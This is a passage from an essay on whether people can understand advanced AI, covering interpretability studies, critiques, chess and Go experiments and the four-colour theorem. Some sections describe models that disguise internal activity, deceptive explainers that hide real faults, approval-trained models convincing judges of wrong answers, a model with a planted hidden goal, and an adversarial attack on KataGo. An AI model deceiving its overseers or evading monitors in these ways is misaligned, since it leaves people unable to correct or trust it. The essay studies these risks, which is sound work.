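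McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a single description that covers both methods. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. They also show that the number of frequencies required grows slowly, as the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock.

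Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are the same thing. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as typical examples, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined each group's activity together rather than unit by unit. In both networks, this activity formed the flat disc expected from midpoints. They found the same result in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally.

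They tested 59-hour clocks, not the original 113-hour one. If the conclusion carries over, step 2 above is wrong about the mechanism, because the network adds the waves for *a* and *b* together and the hidden units then extract the total. The findings about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores would still be correct. The original tests could easily miss such an error, because they mostly checked what the network had computed at each stage rather than how it had computed it.

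The results have been hard to extend to other tasks. McCracken and colleagues write that one group generalised the Clock to networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list), but another group examined such networks and found a different mechanism. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that exact analysis would be difficult for other kinds of clock arithmetic, because not every operation has a known formula to look for.

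Several teams took almost three years to reach the current account of a tiny network that does one kind of sum. Because companies release far larger models every few months, this supports the weaker claim that understanding is falling behind. It does not support the strong claim, because the researchers never encountered an idea they could not grasp. They corrected earlier accounts by studying more networks and grouping the hidden units differently.

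### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can grade an explanation of a network by how much it helps them prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

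Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is without any explanation of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used the network's division into three parts to find a much shorter proof, which took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95% on average. Proofs that relied on the full explanation took only about two to four million operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70%, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

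The networks actually make mistakes on fewer than 30% of inputs. The guarantee is low because a proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained contributions can each add or subtract up to 0.01. If they vary independently, they will mostly cancel and shift the result by about 0.1. But if the proof cannot rule out that they all push in the same direction, it must allow for a shift of 1, enough to change the answer.

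Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs, and suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the leftovers cancel. If they are right, a cleverer prover would face the same problem. They also found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. The method has so far worked only on toy networks.

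### Tracing one answer in a large model

Some of what researchers found in small networks also appears in large ones. Pierucci and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles and use the circles for calendar arithmetic. But a language model also uses the same weights for thousands of other tasks.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a second network to imitate the model's hidden layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Unlike most of the model's own units, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Then, for a given prompt, they calculated how strongly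 each active feature pushed the others and the final answer up or down. They drew these effects as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph and removed the weakest arrows.

For example, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

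Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure may not hold for a random sample of what users type. Even on prompts of a few dozen words, they needed a few hours to make sense of a graph.

The graphs also treat the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. Whatever the imitation fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. The imitation may also reach the same result as the original by a different route, so it is important to test the graph's account by intervening on the original. Each graph covers only one prompt, so the one about Dallas does not show whether the model would name the state for a town that rarely appeared in its training data.

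### Putting internal activity into words

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity directly into language. Pierucci and colleagues describe two recent methods. The first is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues reported on in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses Jacobians to find patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. If a pattern early in a sentence makes "Paris" more likely ten words later, the lens can label the pattern "Paris" before the model has written the word.

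Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they can recover this way J-space, and liken it to a global workspace, a term from psychology for the information that a mind makes available to all its parts. J-space is only part of the model's activity. The lens finds patterns that could affect the model's words, so it can miss patterns that shape its behaviour in other ways. A pattern outside J-space may still fit human concepts, just as physicists can explain how cyclists keep their balance even though the cyclists themselves cannot.

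The second method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one component to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The difference between the rebuilt pattern and the original indicates how much information the description left out, which exposes descriptions that are too vague. But even a description that allows a perfect reconstruction could mislead human readers, because two components that train together could come to use a phrase as a code with a meaning different from its ordinary one.

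### The case against the field

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the best-known case against research into the insides of networks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Much of it reviews the field's past results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Another team found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the units that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and the units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

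Two months before the essay appeared, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are related to the method behind attribution graphs, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude in the essay that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That goes too far, given what researchers now know about networks that do addition, but none of the essay's examples from large models had yet led to a dependable tool.

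They also argue that the failures were to be expected, because language models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph were enough, the model could have been far smaller. A summary would also lose the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

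The network that adds is a counterexample to the point about size. It uses more than 200,000 weights for a task that takes one line of ordinary code, so a network can be much larger than its task requires. An explanation can also be longer than a paragraph, since people can consult it a page at a time.

In a public debate from September 2023, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that any network that works well on new examples must have a description shorter than its weights. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients could fit the text that GPT-3 trained on, but would be useless on any other text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and works well on new text, so in his view it must be doing something simpler than its size suggests.

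Part of Bushnaq's reasoning is that many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. If a network only ever uses the product of two weights, it makes no difference whether they are 2 and 6 or 3 and 4, so the two weights count as one. The true complexity of a network can therefore be much lower than the number of its weights, but it can still be high. If GPT-3 had only a thousandth of its apparent complexity, the remaining 175 million numbers would take more than five years to read at one a second. Even a short description may be unreadable, so Bushnaq's argument gives a reason to think there is structure to find, but not that it will be easy to follow.

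His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, pointed to a study of how the small language model GPT-2 decides whether to end a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The study's description was huge but still did not account for all of the model's performance. Bushnaq replied that the researchers had divided the network into the wrong pieces. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop and asked which ones belonged to the web browser would also get a mess, even though the browser's program is orderly. He said the addition network was the only case he could think of where researchers had probably got the explanation right.

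### Why Nanda expects no high reliability

Nanda, who went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks the field will provide a dependable safeguard against superintelligent systems. In 2025 he suggested that a "highly reliable" safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and argued that current lines of research are unlikely to produce one.

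His reasons are mostly about evidence. The tools miss things, and researchers have no way to measure how much. Models seem to have a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases alongside their tidy mechanisms. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are among the tidy mechanisms, but he is not sure. Finding a mechanism for deception would show that a model can deceive, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that it can't, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools misread it.

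Nanda does not think testing a model's behaviour is any more reliable than studying its insides, and he wants to combine the two. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but the second check adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first. Even a mediocre check on a model's internal activity is therefore useful if it catches dangerous cases that behavioural tests miss.

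In late 2025 his team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of narrower problems where it could measure progress. One tool that suits this approach is the probe, a simple formula that estimates a single property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a request is harmful. Probes take little enough computation to run on every conversation. The baseline that outperformed DeepMind's sparse autoencoders was also a probe, so that result favours one method of looking inside models over another.

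Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour looking inside networks, and recommend starting from patterns across many units, as psychologists start from moods and habits instead of neurons, and then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. Pierucci and colleagues cite one success of this kind, in which researchers found a single direction in a model's activity that governed whether it refused requests. Removing that direction made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

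### Human limits and present methods

Few of these criticisms concern the limits of human thought. The problems with saliency maps and the BERT unit came from particular methods, and researchers discovered them by running better controls. Even a researcher with perfect memory would lack an answer key, struggle to prove that something is absent, and have trouble with a model that disguises its internal activity.

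The argument about terabytes and paragraphs depends on human limits only if the explanation has to fit in one person's head at one time. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to describe AI at a coarser level, which amounts to rejecting premise 3, the requirement that an explanation include every step. They do not conclude that people cannot understand AI.

People need hours to read an attribution graph. This is also a human limit, and for now a serious one, but software could take over some of the work. Nanda believes that AI systems will probably do a great deal of interpretability research before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he says he cannot predict what thousands of years' worth of such work would achieve. He is therefore not very confident in his own pessimism, and that pessimism gives little support to premise 4, the claim that no aid will ever be enough.

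### Whether stronger models are harder to interpret

The strong claim needs a reason to expect today's difficulties to persist or get worse as models improve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported in 2019 that Chris Olah expected the difficulty to rise, fall and then rise again. Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have only half-learned the relevant concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. A weak image classifier, for example, might recognise a wolf by some mixture of fur and snow. As models approached human ability, their concepts would become crisper and more like ours, making the models easier to interpret. Beyond that point, their concepts would become increasingly alien, and the models would get harder to interpret again.

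Only the last part of the conjecture supports the strong claim, and that part has the least evidence. Researchers have explained almost all of a network that does addition, and have gained some insight into a quarter of the prompts they gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results don't measure the trend, because the tasks, methods and standards of success differed. A fair test would apply one method, with the same amount of effort, to a series of similar models of increasing strength. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but this concerns the text a model produces as it works, not what researchers can find inside it.

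If networks come to resemble one another as they improve, researchers could apply what they learn from one to another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even when they train on different kinds of data. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would then represent the same things as similar, so both would place a cat closer to a dog than to a lorry.

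According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues later found that the signs of overall convergence became much weaker once measures of similarity were corrected for model size, though agreement on near neighbours persisted. Two models may therefore both place cats close to dogs but differ in how they relate animals as a whole to vehicles. This local agreement would still help researchers transfer labels between models, but they could not assume that a complete map of one model would fit another.

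The strong claim depends on whether people can learn the concepts that models share. Some researchers have proposed that features common to many networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain, which would be encouraging. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same distinction even if humans had no adequate description of it. Similarly, bees and many birds can see ultraviolet markings that are invisible to people, who discovered them with cameras.

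## Experiments on people learning from stronger systems

To test whether people can learn a distinction that only a machine makes, researchers can try to teach it to them. If premise 4 is true, and no tool, teaching or AI assistance can make up the difference, such attempts should fail once the concept is far enough beyond what people know. Chess and Go are good games for these experiments because people have studied them for centuries, programs have been much better than people at both for years, and researchers can measure whether a player has improved.

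### What AlphaZero knew that people did not

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that its network represents many concepts that human players use.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for M − H, where M is the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero and H is human knowledge. Since nobody can list everything that chess players know, they used recorded games as a stand-in. They fed the network more than 17,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and more than 17,000 from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent patterns of activity in a late layer. AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and grandmasters'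 games produced 7,857. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games.

To find particular concepts, they used the way AlphaZero picks a move, which is to explore possible continuations and estimate who would win from each. They took a continuation that it preferred and one that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity at every position in both. Then they looked for a concept vector *v*, a list of weights with one weight for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a position a score, written *v*·*z*. The vector has to satisfy

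*v*·*z*⁺ₜ > *v*·*z*⁻ₜ

for every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ is the activity *t* moves into the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in the rejected one. Among the vectors that do this, the method picks one with small weights, most of them zero. Suppose a layer has three units, with activity 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so this vector may stand for something that the preferred plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

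Many of the vectors either represented ideas that players already knew or applied to only one position. To improve their chances of finding new ideas, Schut and colleagues searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then put the vectors through two filters.

The researchers first filtered the vectors by whether another AI could learn the concepts they represented. For each vector, they collected positions where AlphaZero's plan fitted it. The AI student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

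The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns typical of human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors and left fewer than 2% of the original ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

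Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title, then took part in three phases.

1. Each player chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The players saw the same puzzles again, with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

Nobody named the concepts or told the players which one a puzzle illustrated. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but each score is based on only 12 to 16 of them.

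| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

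In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3 at move nine, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where Black could attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This led to the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn was on h6.

Four moves after the bishop goes to g5, White lets Black take the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, in return for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White still comes out ahead because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were not on h6, White would have a losing position. Grandmasters know that one can provoke a pawn into advancing or sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack. AlphaZero combined the two ideas for a long-term advantage, and went on developing its pieces after the sacrifice.

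The same grandmaster missed a second puzzle on this concept, in which AlphaZero moved its queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and would be better placed for the sacrifice, which was "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept, but solved two of the four new ones in the last phase.

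The other two were failures, and players did worse after the lesson than before on two of the study's 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues mention differences in difficulty and overthinking as possible reasons. A player who has just studied a dozen surprising moves may reject an ordinary move even when it is right. The scoring also treats only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a good alternative counts as a failure.

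### How much the grandmasters learned

The players improved on eight concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time, so this pattern could be luck, though it probably isn't. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 0.12, but because gains and losses come in whole puzzles, it must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

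The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The puzzles before and after the training were different, although the researchers divided them at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this. The researchers used this control for their AI students but not for the grandmasters.

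The grandmasters could not have been copying moves, because the final puzzles were new to them. The player who explained the queen move also gave reasons for it that other players could check. This is evidence that they understood the chess, but not that they understood the network. A grandmaster who has learned when to provoke the pawn knows the purpose of AlphaZero's move and can sometimes predict it, without knowing how the network's layers compute it.

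Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It shows that people can learn at least some concepts that only a machine had learned, but not how much of a machine's knowledge they could learn. The study filtered out any concept that another version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters were never shown such concepts. Supporting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand everything important about a system's behaviour would also require evidence about the concepts that were filtered out.

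Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, suggest that some of what remains may be less familiar. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". However, a layer near the output mainly has to determine a move, and may have discarded the information about the centre after earlier layers had used it.

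### Go players after AlphaGo

Studies of Go involve far more people. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that difference, the human should win about one game in 1,600. Serious players now routinely learn from programs of this kind.

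Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of play rose and players tried more moves that nobody had played in the same position before. A related study, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, found that quality had been fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most.

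Shin also used a natural experiment to test whether the programs caused the improvement. Players in the Korean army had no access to the programs during that period and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The comparison is imperfect because military service may also leave less time to practise.

Some of the improvement is probably imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen the same move. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, as one would expect if people were copying. Copying also raises the scores in Shin's study, because a program does the scoring, so a player can score well on a memorised opening without understanding its purpose.

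But a Go game soon reaches a position that neither player has seen before, where memorised moves no longer help. In an essay about Shin's work, Henrik Karlsson reports that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised, and that moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. The players had evidently learned something general about which moves are good, without needing to know how the program worked internally.

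### A strategy that beats a superhuman program

In another Go experiment, people learned about a weakness in the program itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. Although the attacker plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it, it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions for every move.

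Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of these games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other people have used the strategy to defeat several other superhuman programs.

Pelrine could not have done this by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, since his opponents replied differently each time. He understood a weakness well enough to predict what KataGo would overlook in a new game. He had not read its weights, and KataGo could outplay him in ordinary games. A person can therefore understand where a system goes wrong at a task even when the system is better at that task.

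A program found this weakness, which people had not exploited, as far as Wang and colleagues know, despite using KataGo since 2019. That counts against premise 4, because AI assistance helped people understand another AI system. The understanding was still partial. A few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently to two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, but Wang and colleagues did not work out why those units respond incorrectly to rings.

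Knowing about the weakness was also not enough to remove it. KataGo's developer added positions with rings to its training, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a modified attacker beat a later version in 65% of games. After the developer added the new attacks to the training, the researchers found another of the same kind. Humans can easily play these positions correctly.

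### Models that teach their users

The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's moves but not ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should use conversation to help people understand how the models work. A model would track what the user knows and where she is confused, and choose its explanations accordingly, as a tutor does.

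One proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with help. Its example is a conversational version of AlphaZero that finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. The system introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answers questions. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, to find out why their plans fail.

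This example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment. They expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate. Each student's answers change the model's next response, so no two students get the same lesson, and researchers cannot easily tell whether a good result came from the method, the student or the conversation.

The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say conversation may miss important behaviours of a deceptive model, and that methods that inspect a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two by altering parts of a model while it explains what is happening, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes it did not choose. It is unclear whether this would expose a lie, because a capable model might tell a story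 that fits the changes.

### New words for machine concepts

The name "super_chess_37" comes from related work on new words (neologisms). John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in early 2025 that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary. A person's concept of "good", for example, may differ from that of a model that has learned which answers earn high scores.

The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. The training examples pair requests that contain the word with answers that have the intended property. In the first experiments, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

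In a second paper from 2025, Hewitt and colleagues taught models new words for other properties, including flattery and wrong answers, and asked the models what the words meant. They checked a definition by substituting it for the new word in an ordinary request. If the model behaved as if it had seen the word, the definition had captured at least part of the word's effect. Some definitions that no person would have guessed worked. One model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers, and asking for a "lack" answer produced very short replies.

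These experiments show that a word can control a model's behaviour and that researchers can test the model's explanation of the word. They do not yet show that people can learn a machine's concept this way, because the experiments mostly used properties people already understood, such as length. "Lack" is unfamiliar only as a label, since everyone knows what a short answer is. For a concept such as the one behind the bishop move, a new word would give people a name, but they would probably still need the puzzles to learn the concept.

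### Answers that people can check

A person may also rely on a stronger system without learning its concepts if she can tell whether its answers are right. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They rewarded the larger model in one role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in another for wrong solutions that fooled it. They also trained the small model to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

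People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones. The helpful solutions had become easier to follow for people as well as for the small model. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder to read, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. However, training for clarity improved the model's accuracy less than training for correctness alone.

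The judges could have solved these problems themselves with more time, so the experiment tested them under time pressure rather than on reasoning beyond human ability. The theory of debate also relies on a weak judge, and experiments on debate widen the gap between the judge and the AI systems by giving the systems information that the judge lacks. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they had not read, while two models that had read them argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, and found that people who heard two AI advisers argue against each other judged about 10% more accurately than those who heard only one adviser.

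The judges in Khan's experiment lacked the text, but they could have understood it. The result supports using debate when a person has too little time or information. It is weaker evidence that debate helps when the judge could not grasp the deciding point even after reading it.

### Feeling that one understands

With all these methods, people may believe they have understood when they have not. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the device had exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts such as the names of capitals, perhaps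 because people mistake being able to use a zip for knowing how it works.

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues gave people without technical training explanations of an AI system's individual decisions. Each explanation listed how much each fact about a case had counted, and the participants had to work out for themselves how the system behaved in general. Their confidence in their own understanding dropped when the researchers examined it.

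Training can make this worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, a common method, and then had people judge the answers. The models got better at convincing the judges without getting better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. Nobody had told the models to deceive, but convincing wrong answers earned the same approval as right ones.

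The danger grows as models become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. They measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether they understood anything better. But a system that is more persuasive than a champion debater could probably also make a false account of itself sound right, so feeling convinced by its explanation is poor evidence that the explanation is true.

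Learners can guard against an illusion of understanding by testing what they can do with an explanation. The grandmasters could have called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting" under such an illusion, but their scores on new puzzles are harder to explain that way. Pelrine's wins over KataGo are even better evidence, because no examiner had to decide whether his answers matched a machine's.

### Trusting an AI that explains an AI

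If people learn how one AI system works from another system's explanations, they need a reason to trust the second system. Using a third system to check the second raises the same question about the third. The regress stops when someone can test an explanation without relying on the honesty of the system that produced it.

In 2023 an OpenAI team had the language model GPT-4 explain the units of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read texts that had activated a unit and wrote a short description of what activated it, such as a topic or type of phrase. It then used only that description to predict how strongly the unit would respond to each word in a set of texts. The description's score was the correlation between these predictions and the unit's actual responses. Of about 307,000 units, just over 1,000 had a description that scored 0.8 or more.

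People can use this score without trusting GPT-4, because anyone can run GPT-2 and measure the activity. If GPT-4 invents a description, the predictions will usually be wrong. But the score covers only the texts that the team tried, so it may miss a rare response. Also, since GPT-4 both writes and reads the descriptions, a phrase could become a private code, as with the natural language autoencoder. Having people make some of the predictions would reveal that.

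Researchers can also test an explainer on a system with a hidden property they already know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Researchers could give an AI explainer the same test, and its results would be some evidence of how well it would find hidden properties that nobody had planted.

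That evidence would be weak if the explainer could tell planted faults from real ones, because a deceptive explainer might report every planted fault and not mention a real one. Using an older, less capable model as the explainer reduces this risk, because such a model is less able to recognise a test or sustain a lie, but it is also more likely to miss what the stronger system is doing.

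## What mathematics shows about proofs nobody can read through

For fifty years mathematicians have accepted some theorems whose proofs nobody can read in full. This bears on premise 3, the requirement to follow every step, and on premise 4, the claim that no aid can compensate for human cognitive limits. It is weaker evidence about AI systems themselves, because someone can understand a machine's proof without understanding the machine. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because people can in principle break any proof into statements that each follow from earlier ones by a simple rule, whereas the intermediate results inside a network are numbers whose meaning nobody has written down.

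### Four colours

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890, so a proof that people can read through may still be wrong.

Most of Kempe's plan survived. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has three, removing it leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. The three neighbours leave one of those colours free for the missing country, so the original map also needs only four, which contradicts the assumption.

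If the country has four neighbours, they may use up all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Swapping red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries that contains the red neighbour frees red, unless the patch also contains the green neighbour. In that case the patch separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue. With five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps that can interfere with each other, which was the mistake Heawood found.

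In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the five-neighbour case with a list of 1,834 larger arrangements of countries, which they later cut to 1,482. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that no such map could contain any of them. The largest arrangements have a ring of 14 countries around them, and a ring of that size has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

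The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changes what mathematical knowledge is. Until then, he thought, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning check all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that a machine worked properly, as in an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Some of Simon's proofs are too long for the others to check, so they fill the gaps in their own papers with "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer is the same kind of appeal, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable than that Simon is.

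Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. If he is right, better checking could remove the doubt even if nobody ever read the whole argument, and this is roughly what happened. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on checking Appel and Haken's work and in 1997 published their own version, with 633 arrangements. The part done by hand had worried them as much as the part done by computer, because as far as they knew nobody had checked all of the handwork. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. His version used the same 633 arrangements and included a proof that the program testing them was correct.

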